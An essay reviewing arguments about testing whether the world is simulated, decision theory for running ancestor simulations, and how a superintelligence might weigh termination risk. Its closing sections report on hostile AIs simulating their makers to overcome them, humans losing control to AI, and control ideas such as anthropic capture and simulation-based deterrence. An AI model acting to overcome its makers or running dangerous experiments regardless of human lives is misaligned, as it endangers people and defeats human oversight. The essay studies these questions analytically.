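| What the simulators do | Chance of termination with the revelation | Chance without it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often end a world that makes the discovery | 11% | 1% | +0.003% |
| Usually repair it | 2% | 1% | +0.0003% |
| Ignore the discovery | 1% | 1% | 0 |
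| Want a discovery, and often end worlds that don't make one | 1% | 11% | −0.003% |

Since nobody knows which simulators we have, the sensible figure is an average across the possibilities. If there is a 20% chance of the first kind, a 10% chance of the last kind and a 70% chance of simulators who don't care, the average difference is one percentage point and the added risk is 0.0003%. If the 20% and the 10% were swapped, the probe would make the world slightly safer. Greene's conclusion therefore requires that simulators who would end a world over a discovery be more likely, or more ruthless, than those who would end it for lack of one.

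The value of *r* should also include false alarms, because a mistaken result that convinced everyone would change history as much as a correct one. But it should exclude discoveries that would have happened anyway, since a physicist who declines to look doesn't prevent those. For example, someone studying cosmic rays for other reasons might notice a cubic pattern.

The factors are also linked, because simulators who are watching could fake the results, as Slate Star Codex argued. If hostile simulators would prevent 99 of every 100 revelations this way, the risk in the first row of the table falls from 0.003% to 0.00003%.

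### What an answer would be worth

Greene expects most people to agree that the end of the world would be many times worse than new knowledge would be good. It matters how many times worse. Let *V* be the value of knowing that the world is a simulation, and *L* the loss if it ends. If the boring result is worth nothing and the experiment costs nothing, the expected value of probing is roughly

*c* × *r* × [*V* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × *L*]

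The probability that we live in a simulation and the chance that an experiment would reveal it scale the expected benefit and the expected loss equally, so neither affects which is larger. If a revelation adds a one-in-ten chance of termination, the experiment is justified only if knowing the truth is worth more than a tenth of everything termination would destroy. If it adds a one-in-a-million chance, knowing the truth must be worth more than a millionth of that, or about 8,000 lives at today's population. A physicist therefore can't defend an experiment by saying that it probably won't work, because a lower chance of success reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion as the danger.

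A result that shows no sign of a simulation may still have some value, because better cosmic-ray measurements are useful to people who don't care about simulations. It is also by far the more likely outcome. But in the example with a risk of one in 30,000, the result would have to be worth one 30,000th of the world to justify the risk, and a cosmic-ray measurement is unlikely to be worth that much.

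People disagree about how useful it would be to know whether the world is simulated. One Slate Star Codex reader saw no consequences, while another hoped that people could find shortcuts in the program, such as faster-than-light travel. A more modest use would be in planning. Saad points out that even a tiny constant chance of shutdown each year makes the distant future count for less. At 0.1% a year, the world has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. People who learned that they faced such a risk would have reason to spend more on the present and less on the far future. They might also take more care not to overload the simulators' computer.

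In a research simulation, *V* and the added chance of termination tend to rise together, because both depend on how much people change their behavior after learning the truth. If they carried on exactly as before, the knowledge would be worth little beyond the satisfaction of having it, but it would not spoil the simulation's data. If it transformed their plans, it could be worth a great deal, but it would also be more likely to spoil the data.

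The simulators might instead reward a discovery. Another Slate Star Codex reader wondered whether the simulation is a test, with a huge prize for working out the truth. Greene accepts that a possible reward could in principle justify a probe, but he knew of nobody who had seriously defended one that way. If simulators were as likely to give a reward as to end the world, the reward would have to be about as good as the end of the world is bad to justify the probe. Game designers do hide things for players to find, so the idea isn't absurd. But Greene at least bases his case for termination on how programmers and researchers behave now, while a prize worth as much as the world has no comparable precedent.

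### How much termination would destroy

If the world ended today, eight billion people would die, probably without noticing, but most of the loss might be future lives. Kent roughly estimated that loss at 10¹⁷ lives, by assuming that the Earth could support ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for another billion years. But a simulated world might not have lasted that long anyway. If it had a 0.1% chance of being shut down each year, it would last another thousand years on average, long enough for about 10¹¹ lives. That is a millionth of Kent's figure, but still more than ten times the number of people alive today.

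Saad gives other reasons why termination might be less bad than it looks. Intelligent life will end eventually, and whenever it does, the last generation will have its lives and projects cut short. From an impartial point of view, it is no worse for this to happen to us than to a later generation. This is a fair point about the last generation, but it leaves out everyone who would have lived in between. Whether their absence is a loss depends on whether their lives would have been good, and Saad allows that if the future held more suffering than happiness, an early end could be the better outcome. But he warns against acting on such a judgment too soon, just as someone on a slowly leaking ship shouldn't jump overboard while the crew might still fix the leak.

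A referee of Greene's paper suggested that the end of a simulation is much less bad than the destruction of the basement level, because conscious life would continue outside. People very like us might also exist in parallel simulations. Greene replied that much the same is true if we live at the basement level. Many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite, in which case it contains people just like us somewhere far away, but few people take that as a reason to worry less about nuclear war.

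According to *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, eternal inflation implies that infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours exist. Whether this should make us less concerned about our own destruction depends on why we were concerned. A father wouldn't comfort his crying daughter any less because identical girls were crying in remote regions of the universe, since he cares about her in particular. But someone who wanted humanity to survive because it is unique would have to reconsider if the theory is true. So Greene's reply works for people who care about particular lives, as nearly everyone does, and less well for those who care only that something like humanity exists.

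Copies in other simulations may also be less safe than copies in distant galaxies. Turchin and colleagues imagine ten exact copies of a person in ten simulations, nine of which end, and leave open whether the person survives through the tenth copy. But if the ten worlds are alike, their physicists will probably run the same probe. If the worlds also share the flaw it detects, physicists in all ten could discover it, and their worlds could face the same response. Civilizations in distant parts of an infinite universe don't depend on the same computer or operators.

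The simulators might also move people elsewhere before switching the machine off. Turchin and colleagues think that termination would be less of a problem if the simulators put everyone in a paradise-like afterlife, which they could run slowly to save computing power. Greene mentions that simulators might feel morally obliged to do this. He compares this hope to speculative theology and doesn't rely on it, because people's moral beliefs already differ widely and those of simulators are much harder to predict.

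The suffering in our world is some evidence against such kindness. Turchin and colleagues argue that benevolent simulators would mostly avoid re-creating a past full of suffering, so whoever runs a world with dying children in it is probably more or less indifferent. But they suggest that kind simulators might switch off people's experience during the worst pain and leave them with only a false memory of it. Unless ours do this, they are probably among the simulators least likely to rescue anyone. Saad adds that an afterlife run by simulators could be terrible, which would make transfer worse than termination.

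### A theory on which shutdown harms nobody

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2025) argues that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the experience of the people inside. He starts from the question of what a person should expect to experience next, rather than from what the world is like, as is usual in physics.

In Müller's theory, a person at a given moment is a "self state", which the most developed version represents as a string of bits. The same state can occur in a brain and in any number of computers, but the person is the state and not any of the places where it occurs. The likely next states are those that an ideal method of prediction would infer from the present one, roughly those that take little extra information to compute from it. The number of copies does not affect these probabilities, so Müller also rejects the step in the simulation argument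 from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated".

Müller imagines Charlie, who lives in a simulation on your desk. One set of probabilities describes what will happen to the Charlie you see on the screen, and another describes what Charlie will experience. The two are nearly equal as long as the program runs undisturbed. Suppose you then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The Charlie on the screen will soon be astonished. But nothing in Charlie's own state made a rabbit likely, so Charlie will probably go on experiencing the ordinary world without one. The astonished person on the screen is no longer the Charlie you knew, though that person is just as conscious and remembers Charlie's past.

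Shutting the program down has a similar effect. The Charlie on the screen is gone, but given Charlie's state, the same simulated world is still the best guess about what comes next, so Charlie's experience continues there almost exactly as before. Müller compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, because destroying it doesn't affect the characters. He makes this claim for closed simulations, which run without outside interference. If simulators edit memories or fake a probe's readings, their simulation isn't closed, and what they see on their screens may differ from what the people inside experience.

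If this were right, the loss *L* would be close to zero for anyone in a closed simulation. But the evidence for it is thin. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls the shutdown claim a counterintuitive prediction of the theory, one that physics and computer science do not support on their own. Müller designed the theory to agree with established physics in ordinary experiments, so those experiments can't confirm the shutdown claim. Someone who switches off Charlie's world will see a blank screen whether or not Charlie's experience continues, and Charlie can't report back. Müller accepts that only the person concerned could ever learn the outcome.

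Someone who gives the theory a one-in-ten chance of being true should therefore treat termination as about a tenth less bad, which lowers the 270,000 expected deaths in the earlier example to about 240,000. Only someone almost certain of the theory could use it to justify the probe by Greene's standard, and that person would have just as little reason to object to switching off a closed simulation with billions of people inside.

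## Deciding whether to run simulations of one's own

By the logic of the simulation argument, anyone who decides to run detailed simulations of people has some reason to suspect that they are simulated too. Deciding to build a particle detector provides no such evidence. If simulators tend to end worlds that start running simulations, perhaps because the simulations take too much computing power, then deciding to run them is also evidence that one's own world is in danger. Greene works through the problem with the case of a computer scientist called Margaret.

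### Margaret's choice

Margaret is writing a program that will simulate her own past millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events in each run. Each run takes only a few seconds of her time, but the simulated Margaret can't tell her life from an unsimulated one. To prevent nested simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run simulations herself. Otherwise, she lives out a natural lifespan.

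While writing a simulation program, Margaret wonders whether she is simulated herself. She reasons that she almost certainly is, unless the Margaret at the basement level, the unsimulated one, fails to finish the program or decides not to use it. A few years later the program works, and she can rule out failure, because either she is the basement-level Margaret and has just finished it, or she is simulated and the basement-level Margaret must have finished it in order to simulate her. She still needs to know whether the basement-level Margaret uses it. She would love to see the results, but if she is simulated, starting the program will end her life.

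Greene gives the possible outcomes these values:

| | She runs the program | She refrains |
|---|---|---|
| She is at the basement level | 1 | 0 |
| She is simulated | −1 | 0 |

These values make the results as good as her death would be bad. Greene chose them to favor running the program, since most people would consider death far worse than missing the results.

### What the evidence suggests and what the act would cause

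Philosophers disagree about how to choose in cases like this. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best sign of a good outcome, while causal decision theorists choose the act that would do most to bring one about. Saad illustrates the difference with voting. Suppose you know that your vote won't change the result, but that people who think like you will vote for the better candidate only if you do, and that she will probably win only if they do. On evidential decision theory you should vote, because your voting is a sign that she will win, but on causal decision theory you should spend the hour on something more useful, because your vote won't make anyone else vote.

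To calculate the evidential value of an act *A*, multiply the value *u* of each possible situation *w* by the probability of *w* given that you do *A*, and add up the results:

value of *A* = Σ *p*(*w* | *A*) × *u*(*w*)

Refraining is worth 0 to Margaret whether or not she is simulated. The value of running the program depends on how likely she is to be simulated, given that she runs it. If she runs it, the unsimulated Margaret runs it too, because she either is that Margaret or exists only because that Margaret ran the program. Suppose there are a million simulated Margarets and one in a hundred of them gets as far as running the program. Then 10,000 simulated Margarets and one unsimulated Margaret run it, so running it is worth about −0.9998, and she should refrain.

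Greene's argument relies on a correlation between the choices of the basement-level Margaret and those of the simulated Margarets, who have the same reasons for and against running the program. The correlation can be quite loose, since by this count running the program would be worth more than 0 only if fewer than one in a million simulated Margarets ran it.

On causal decision theory, Margaret has to treat her situation as fixed, since nothing she does now can change whether she is simulated. Let *c* be her credence that running the program would end her life. Running it is then worth

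(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1) = 1 − 2*c*

This is positive when *c* is below one half and negative when it is above. But *c* depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to run the program, she should think that the basement-level Margaret ran it for the same reasons, which makes *c* nearly 1 and running it a terrible idea. If she therefore expects to refrain, she should think that the basement-level Margaret refrained too, so that there are no simulated Margarets, *c* is close to 0, and running the program looks safe and rewarding. But if she then decides to run it after all, *c* is nearly 1 again and running it is again a terrible idea.

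According to Greene, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce would say that this instability cannot be resolved, so causal decision theory recommends neither running the program nor refraining. Margaret could avoid going back and forth by calculating only once, but the result might be worse. If she initially doubts that she will run the program, so that *c* is 0.2, running it is worth 0.6. She would then run it even though choosing to do so is strong evidence that it will kill her.

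The philosopher Andy Egan described a similar case, in which a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The man would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thought the man obviously shouldn't press it, and treated the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Greene likewise thinks that running Margaret's program is intuitively irrational. He adds that Arntzenius and Joyce's approach gives strange advice in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. In the puzzle, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting in the city he will pick. Under their approach, he should not use a random device to choose, even if half the people who used one would survive.

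With more realistic values the instability matters less. If dying is a thousand times as bad as seeing the results is good, running the program is worth more than 0 only when *c* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Margaret would have to be about 99.9% sure that she was unsimulated before she would prefer to run it.

### One policy for every copy

Greene compares only evidential and causal decision theory. A third approach, functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, removes the instability. If all the Margarets reason the same way, they are carrying out the same decision procedure, and each should choose as if she were setting its result for all of them. Margaret can then no longer suppose that the basement-level Margaret refrained while she herself goes ahead. The best arrangement would be for the basement-level Margaret to run the program and the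 simulated ones to refrain, but none of them can tell which she is.

If a million simulated Margarets all reach the choice, a policy of running the program is worth 1 to one Margaret and −1 to each of a million others. A policy of refraining is worth 0, so if every Margaret's outcome counts equally, they should all refrain. Tossing a coin wouldn't help, because if each Margaret ran the program only on heads, there would be a 50% chance of one success at the basement level and an average of 250,000 deaths in the simulations.

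But if every Margaret refrains, no simulated Margarets ever exist, so refraining prevents a million lives rather than saving them. Greene's value of −1 reflects how much worse it is to die than to go on living, and dying may not be worse than never existing. Someone who thought a good life cut short at forty was better than no life might favor running the program, and a Margaret who cared only about what happens at the basement level would too. Functional decision theory makes her choice consistent, but it doesn't determine how she should value people who exist only because of that choice.

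### From refraining to being unsimulated

Greene argues that what Margaret should believe while she is still writing the program depends on whether she expects to run it. If she expects not to run it, for reasons that would apply equally at the basement level, she should conclude that the basement-level Margaret doesn't run it either and that she is therefore not simulated. If she expects to run it, for reasons that would also apply there, she should conclude that she is simulated. She also has little reason to finish the program if she won't use it.

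Greene thinks people should start from the same reasoning when deciding whether to run ancestor simulations. If we would refrain because they are dangerous, civilizations like ours probably refrain too, and we probably don't live in a simulation. This is a new reason to believe Bostrom's second alternative, that almost no advanced civilizations want to run ancestor simulations, since they might find the simulations fascinating but be afraid to run them.

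Under evidential decision theory, you can consistently believe that you are at the basement level, where nobody can switch you off, and still refrain from running simulations for fear of being switched off, because running them would be evidence that you are not at the basement level. Under causal decision theory, you would lose that reason to refrain once you became confident that you were unsimulated. Greene's two conclusions are therefore compatible only for people who treat their choices as evidence or choose a policy for everyone in their position.

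Margaret's case also leaves out several complications. One is that our simulators might allow some nesting, whereas Margaret knows that she will die if she is simulated and runs the program. Greene replies that the danger would remain substantial unless the simulators allowed a great many layers, and that nobody could know how many they allow. The danger may be greater than this reply suggests. If the basement civilization runs 100 worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the simulators stop the nesting there, then 99% of simulated worlds are in the last permitted layer. The share would still be 99% with a third such layer.

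Simulators unlike us are a bigger problem for the conclusion that we are unsimulated. They may not mind the risk of termination, or may not have thought about it carefully. Margaret might also be a minor character in a simulation of somebody else's past. In any of these cases, her decision not to run simulations is weak evidence of what her simulators did.

Greene answers that this can't give anyone more reason to run simulations. People who can't become confident that they are unsimulated by deciding to refrain still face the danger, which no longer depends on their plans. Greene is right if termination is bad enough. For someone whose credence in being simulated stays at one in three, running the program is worth +1/3 at Greene's original values and about −333 if death is a thousand times worse. So refraining can still be good advice even if we can't be confident that we are unsimulated.

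Some people may also run simulations without ever facing Margaret's question. If they think the characters in a simulation feel nothing, they have no reason to wonder whether they are such characters themselves. Saad estimates about a 60% chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues over the next century. If they do, Saad puts the chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing the simulated minds are conscious at about 40%.

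Others may understand the danger and go ahead anyway. If the technology becomes cheap, a single reckless person could run a great many simulations. Greene replies that nuclear weapons and destructive nanotechnology pose the same problem. Civilizations that can't control such technologies destroy themselves, which would make Bostrom's first alternative true, and those that survive have learned to prevent their use.

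But nuclear weapons and nanotechnology kill people in an unsimulated civilization, whereas running ancestor simulations gives that civilization results without harming it. Civilizations that survive the dangerous technologies may be able to enforce a ban, but they need not have learned to ban simulations in particular. Saad gives only about a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce such a ban if conscious simulations become feasible.

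A few civilizations that run simulations would defeat the conclusion that we are unsimulated. Suppose one civilization in ten reaches the posthuman stage and 99.99% of those refrain, but each of the rest runs a million ancestor simulations. By Bostrom's formula, about 91% of people with experiences like ours would still be simulated. Margaret's reasoning gives many civilizations a good motive to refrain, but Greene's argument works only if nearly all of them do.

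### Whether running simulations is evidence at all

Greene, Bostrom and Kipping hold that people who are about to run ancestor simulations should become much more confident that they are simulated. Thomas disagrees, arguing that if we are simulated, we would learn little from finding that people in our world run simulations about how many are run at the unsimulated basement level.

Suppose you discover a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds. Your odds of being simulated should change by this rule:

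new odds = old odds × *p*(discovery | simulated) / *p*(discovery | unsimulated)

The discovery raises the odds that you are simulated only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people, and they may be less likely. Thomas borrows a point from the philosopher Peter Lewis, that most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations of their own. In the example, the unsimulated world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more, which makes 10,100 simulated worlds. If you knew only that you were in one of these worlds, and were equally likely to be in any of them, the odds of being simulated would be 10,100 to 1. But only 101 of the worlds run simulations, and one of those is the unsimulated world, so finding the laboratory would lower the odds to 100 to 1. If there were only one layer of simulations, finding the laboratory would prove that you were unsimulated.

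You might not know that the laboratory was running simulated worlds. Thomas points out that you would see only computers making noises and have no direct access to what was happening inside them. There is no obvious reason for that sight to be more common in a simulation than outside one.

Thomas's argument casts doubt on Greene's inference from "I am going to run simulations" to "I am almost certainly simulated." Both the evidential case for refraining and the changes in *c* that make causal decision theory unstable depend on this inference. It is sound in Margaret's case, because the program lets its simulated Margarets reach the choice and ends their lives only when they make it. There are many simulated Margarets for every Margaret at the basement level, so a Margaret about to run the program is probably simulated.

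Nothing guarantees this for humanity. Simulators might study only earlier centuries, or they might end each world before its people can build the necessary computers. If the basement civilization runs a million simulations and only one gets far enough to run its own, then one of the two civilizations at that stage is simulated, and the chance of being simulated is one half. If no simulation gets that far, anyone who does must be at the basement level and can run simulations safely. Likewise, if Margaret starts the program and is still alive a minute later, she can be confident that she is unsimulated.

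The same paper includes Thomas's argument that we are probably simulated already, whatever we decide. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated must be at least 10 to 1.

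We can give a weight of 9 to being unsimulated in a history without simulations, and a weight of 1 to being unsimulated in a history with them. In a history with simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated, so being simulated gets a weight of 100. The two unsimulated weights add up to 10, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10.

The result depends on assigning the 90% and 10% as if you knew you were unsimulated. Thomas does this because our evidence about technology bears on the basement level only if we live there. If you instead assigned 90% and 10% to the two histories before considering who you are, much as Kipping assigned his two halves, your chance of being simulated would be only about 10%.

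If Thomas's argument for being simulated is right, people deciding whether to run simulations already have a high credence that they are simulated, and the danger no longer depends on Greene's step. They would still need some reason to think that simulators end worlds like theirs, which a high credence in being simulated does not provide.

### Choosing which simulations to run

People who can build detailed simulations also have to decide what happens inside them. Saad argues that this choice, too, could be evidence about our own world. He distinguishes salvation simulations, in which people seem to face catastrophes but are protected from them, from doom simulations, in which people are certain to succumb whatever they do. If we learned that humanity would one day run huge numbers of salvation simulations, we would have more reason to think that we lived in one. Someone could therefore give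 us evidence that we are protected by setting up a fund now to pay for salvation simulations once they become possible.

Such a fund could be an excellent investment on evidential decision theory, but it is a waste of money on causal decision theory, because it cannot change whether we are already in a salvation simulation. Saad thinks people who favor causal decision theory should still consider the fund if they are not certain of that theory. For example, suppose you are 90% confident in causal decision theory, on which the fund is worth −1 because of its cost, and 10% confident in evidential decision theory, on which it is worth +1,000. Weighting each value by your confidence gives about +99.

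The value is so large under evidential decision theory because it includes everyone whose choices are correlated with yours. But with this kind of weighting, a theory you consider unlikely can determine your choice just because the values it assigns are enormous. Saad discusses other ways to handle the uncertainty, including ones that limit the influence of high stakes, and admits that the whole idea is "weird and wacky." Like Greene's conclusion that we are unsimulated, it is also weaker if our simulators are not like us, because our plans are then little evidence of theirs.

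The fund couldn't do much about early dangers, such as a nuclear war that would prevent anyone from ever building salvation simulations, because only civilizations that avoid such a war can build them. Saad warns that people who overlook this could spend too much on salvation simulations and too little on preventing such a war.

Saad's advice about what to avoid is more useful. Researchers might want to simulate thousands of civilizations facing nuclear war or pandemics to find out which precautions work. Under evidential decision theory, running these simulations would be bad news if the simulated people were conscious and like us, because it would raise the chance that we are in such a simulation ourselves. Researchers could offset the doomed worlds by simulating a larger number of safe ones, but Saad considers this morally objectionable, and the people in the doomed worlds would still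 suffer. Simulations without conscious inhabitants would be better. Followers of causal decision theory also have a good reason to prefer them, since creating conscious people to study how they die causes harm whatever it implies about our own world.

Avoiding simulations of conscious people would require a reliable way to tell whether simulated people are conscious, and nobody has one. It also would not remove every risk of termination, because a program that stops any simulation using too much computing power would do so whether or not the nested inhabitants were conscious.

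Researchers would also have to decide when their simulations end. Greene points out that if we programmed our simulations to stop just before their inhabitants ran simulations, we would have evidence that our own world was programmed to do the same. Allowing a fixed number of layers of simulations within simulations wouldn't remove the worry, since our world might be in the last layer allowed. Saad suggests running simulations whose inhabitants can't create minds like ours, which would weaken the case that we are simulated. Another suggestion is to give simulated people an easy test that reveals they are simulated. If nearly all simulations included such a test, its absence from our world would be evidence that we aren't simulated. But people who knew they were simulated would be much less useful for studying unsimulated history.

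Saad also warns that, under evidential decision theory, running many short-lived simulations of civilizations like ours would lower our civilization's life expectancy. Researchers who wanted good news about their future would have to keep their simulations running long after they had the data they needed, and pay for the computing power.

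## How a superintelligence might weigh the risk

A superintelligence could reach some of these dangers much sooner than people would. If computing on Earth doubled every year from Bitcoin's 2019 level, it would use up the planet-mass computer in Bostrom's example by about 2082. If an AI built its own computers and doubled their number every month, the same growth would take just over five years. The AI could also run more extreme experiments than people do, including systematic searches for exceptions to physical law.

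A superintelligence might also simulate minds as part of ordinary planning. To predict how a government will react to a proposal, it could model the officials deciding on it, and a detailed enough model of a person might be conscious. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a hostile AI might simulate its own makers early on, perhaps tens to thousands of times, to learn how to overcome them or to make them doubt that they are real. An AI that relied on simulations to predict people would lose more by giving them up than Greene's Margaret, who would lose only some interesting results.

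A superintelligence might not need large research simulations if it could predict people well enough from simpler models. Saad warns against assuming that such AIs will make these simulations obsolete before anyone can run them. But if conscious simulations become feasible, he estimates about a 15% chance that humans will lose control to AIs that choose not to run them.

Saad also notes that we see no other advanced civilizations, which suggests that few have ever been able to trigger a shutdown. He thinks this should raise our estimates of the risk. At the least, it means the universe's long survival is no evidence that a superintelligence can experiment safely.

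### Simulations of AI's arrival

Turchin and colleagues think that simulations of the arrival of the first self-improving AI are among the most probable kinds. They expect a mature AI to study its own origins for practical reasons, such as learning how often AIs with other goals arise elsewhere in the universe, or whether a planned new version of itself would be safe. A benevolent AI might also simulate hostile ones so that no hostile AI could be sure it was not in a simulation, which could take trillions of runs. An alien AI would have similar reasons to simulate us, so the simulators need not be our descendants.

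Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation of AI's arrival to end soon after the new AI appears. If the simulators stopped it earlier, they would miss the most interesting data. If they let it continue, the new AI would probably start its own simulations of AI's arrival. Each of those might produce another AI that did the same, and the demand for computing power would grow very rapidly. Turchin and colleagues conclude that our world, if it is a simulation of this kind, probably has tens to hundreds of years left.

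The estimates of the number of simulations are guesses about motives, and the figure of trillions depends on a benevolent AI deciding that this is a good use of its computers. The timing is also doubtful, because simulators who want to know how an AI treats people once it has power must keep watching after that point, possibly for centuries of simulated time. They could also limit the new AI's computing power instead of stopping the run.

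Turchin and colleagues support their timing with a version of the doomsday argument, which assumes that you are probably near the middle of whatever period you are in. They suggest that a simulation of the events leading up to advanced AI might cover about 150 years, starting in the early twentieth century. Someone in the middle would have 75 years left. But if the simulation ends when AI arrives, its inhabitants would do better to estimate when it will end from the progress of AI research.

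The date could be evidence of simulation for people, though. Suppose that real history lasts 5,000 years and the 50 years around AI's arrival make up 1% of it. The same 50 years would make up a third of a 150-year simulation. If you were equally likely to find yourself in any year, living in that period would multiply your odds of being in such a simulation by about 33. (Counting people instead of years would give a smaller factor, because the world is so crowded now.)

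The first superintelligence couldn't use this evidence, because in every history, real or simulated, it would appear when AI arrives. It would have to base its credence that it is simulated on an estimate of how many simulated AIs like it exist for each real one.

### Why goals matter as much as credence

Imagine one AI at the basement level and a million simulated copies of it, none of which can tell which it is. They all reason alike, so they follow a single policy, as functional decision theory recommends. An experiment would gain *g* for the copy at the basement level and lose *L* for each simulated copy, because of what the simulators would do in response. Running it everywhere is worth

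*g* − 1,000,000 × *L*

so the experiment pays only if *g* is more than a million times *L*. The threshold is the same for an AI that values only its own outcome, since it has one chance in 1,000,001 of gaining *g* and would otherwise lose *L*.

Every copy is 99.9999% sure that it is simulated, but that doesn't settle what it should do. In the following illustration, the credence stays the same and the decision changes:

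| What the AI values | *g* | *L* | Value of the policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel at the basement level | 1 tonne | 0 | +1 tonne | Experiment |
| Each copy's survival, if the experiment always ends the simulation | Worth 10 survivals | 1 survival | −999,990 | Refrain |
| Each copy's survival, if it ends one simulation in a million | Worth 10 survivals | 0.000001 survivals on average | +9 | Experiment |

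In the first row, a simulated copy has no real steel to lose, so the AI runs the experiment for one extra tonne of steel even though each copy expects its own world to end. The people in those worlds would die too, but their deaths affect the calculation only if the AI values their lives. If it valued each human life as much as a copy's survival, *L* in the second row would rise by eight billion.

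Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reports hearing a similar argument about humans. If we are simulated, we can hope for little more than the computer we run on, but if our world is real, we might settle the whole reachable universe. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should therefore act as if the world is real. Matolcsi doubts this because the simulators' universe might be so much larger than ours that a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything we can see. For the steel-loving AI, *L* is zero only if it expects nothing from the simulators.

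A simulated AI may also not value steel at the basement level, since everything it learned about steel came from the simulated kind. If its goal concerns simulated steel, each simulated copy of the AI could lose a whole world's steel, so the AI should refrain from the experiment. Two AIs with the same training and the same credence could therefore make opposite choices because they interpret "steel" differently.

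### Calculating, testing gently and waiting

An AI that wanted to avoid termination could calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it. This would help if the danger came from discovery or from untested conditions, but a calculation can only apply theories the AI already has. Calculating could also be more likely to overload the simulation, because predicting how a few hundred particles interact might require a large quantum computer, which could be harder to simulate than the particles themselves. The AI would therefore need to know which danger was greater to choose the safer method.

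If the AI did experiment, it could begin with the least revealing tests, starting with existing records, such as decades of cosmic-ray data, because the simulators have already supplied them. It could then test conditions that occur in nature, and finally conditions that don't. It could also decide in advance to stop at the first anomaly. If Greene is right that discoveries are dangerous because they change history, an AI that kept an anomaly to itself and behaved as before might be fairly safe.

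Some simulators might be stricter and, like those Matolcsi describes, also count two other activities as tests of the simulation hypothesis: building successors intelligent enough to realize they are simulated, and colonizing space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to compute a much bigger world. A superintelligence might do both in the ordinary course of expanding, even if it never ran a physics experiment.

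The AI could also wait. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. That is only one part in five billion of what is reachable now, so a thousand years of careful study would forfeit one part in five million. But a shortcut simulation may contain no distant galaxies to reach, so the loss from waiting is greatest at the basement level, where there are no simulators and waiting protects nobody. An AI that valued every copy's survival might accept losing 3,000 galaxies, but one that valued only physical resources would not.

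Simulators might not mind if superintelligence arrived later. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers how its arrival date would affect the amount of computation needed to simulate our world. If the simulation will run until a fixed year, a later arrival may reduce that amount, because there is less time for superintelligent activity. If it will run until someone builds a superintelligence, a delay may increase it, because the simulators have to compute more history. The people inside would probably welcome the extra years. An AI that already existed could reason the same way about delaying any later milestone, provided that no rival would reach it first.

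### Trying to please the simulators

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed several ways to limit what an AI does, one of which relies on the AI suspecting that it is simulated. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes this idea of "anthropic capture", in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. The AI doesn't have to be simulated for this to work. It only has to consider a simulation likely enough, and expect a large enough reward, to outweigh what it gives up by behaving well.

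In his later paper, a draft, Bostrom places simulators in a larger group he calls the cosmic host. The host consists of the beings with the most influence over reality as a whole, which might include distant civilizations, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and that its members may have developed common norms, by dealing with one another directly or by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own.

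Bostrom argues that we should build a superintelligence that respects those norms. One reason is prudence, since simulators can end our world or decide whether anyone in it ever builds a superintelligence. Another reason is moral, and he compares our position to that of a guest, who may have reason to follow the house rules even if they seem odd. He recommends humility and suggests that even approaching the question as a game to win might be a mistake.

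A cooperative AI could be valuable to the host as a trading partner, so Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build one. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI might be allowed to merge with the AI running its simulation, while a hostile one would be shut down or punished. If so, creating AI would be dangerous mainly for worlds whose AI was hostile or uncooperative.

If an AI defers to the simulators, how it treats humans depends on what the simulators want. Bostrom says that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Such an AI might also let people die if it concluded that the simulators wanted to study a catastrophe. Bostrom also makes a more modest suggestion that avoids this problem, which is to give the AI goals that are easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1%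 chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences would have little to gain from a dangerous experiment, whatever it believed about the simulators.

### A promise to simulate the AI later

People might be able to influence what an AI expects from its simulators. In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson proposed a last defense against an AI that people could no longer control. He suggested convincing the AI that it might be living in a simulation run by a friend of humanity, who would reward it for treating people well and punish it for treating them badly. Nelson admitted that no human would accept this reasoning, but he thought an AI might.

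The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, which they will torture unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender. Nelson doubted that Elga would surrender if he were in that position.

Nelson worked through an example with two programmers, Alice and Bob. Each intends to build a friendly AI, but Bob will accidentally build one that cares only about its own reward, and nobody knows which of them will fail. They toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. Before the toss, Alice promises that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate the AI Bob would have built and reward it only if it leaves people reasonably free. The selfish AI therefore exists whoever wins, and it sees the same things either way.

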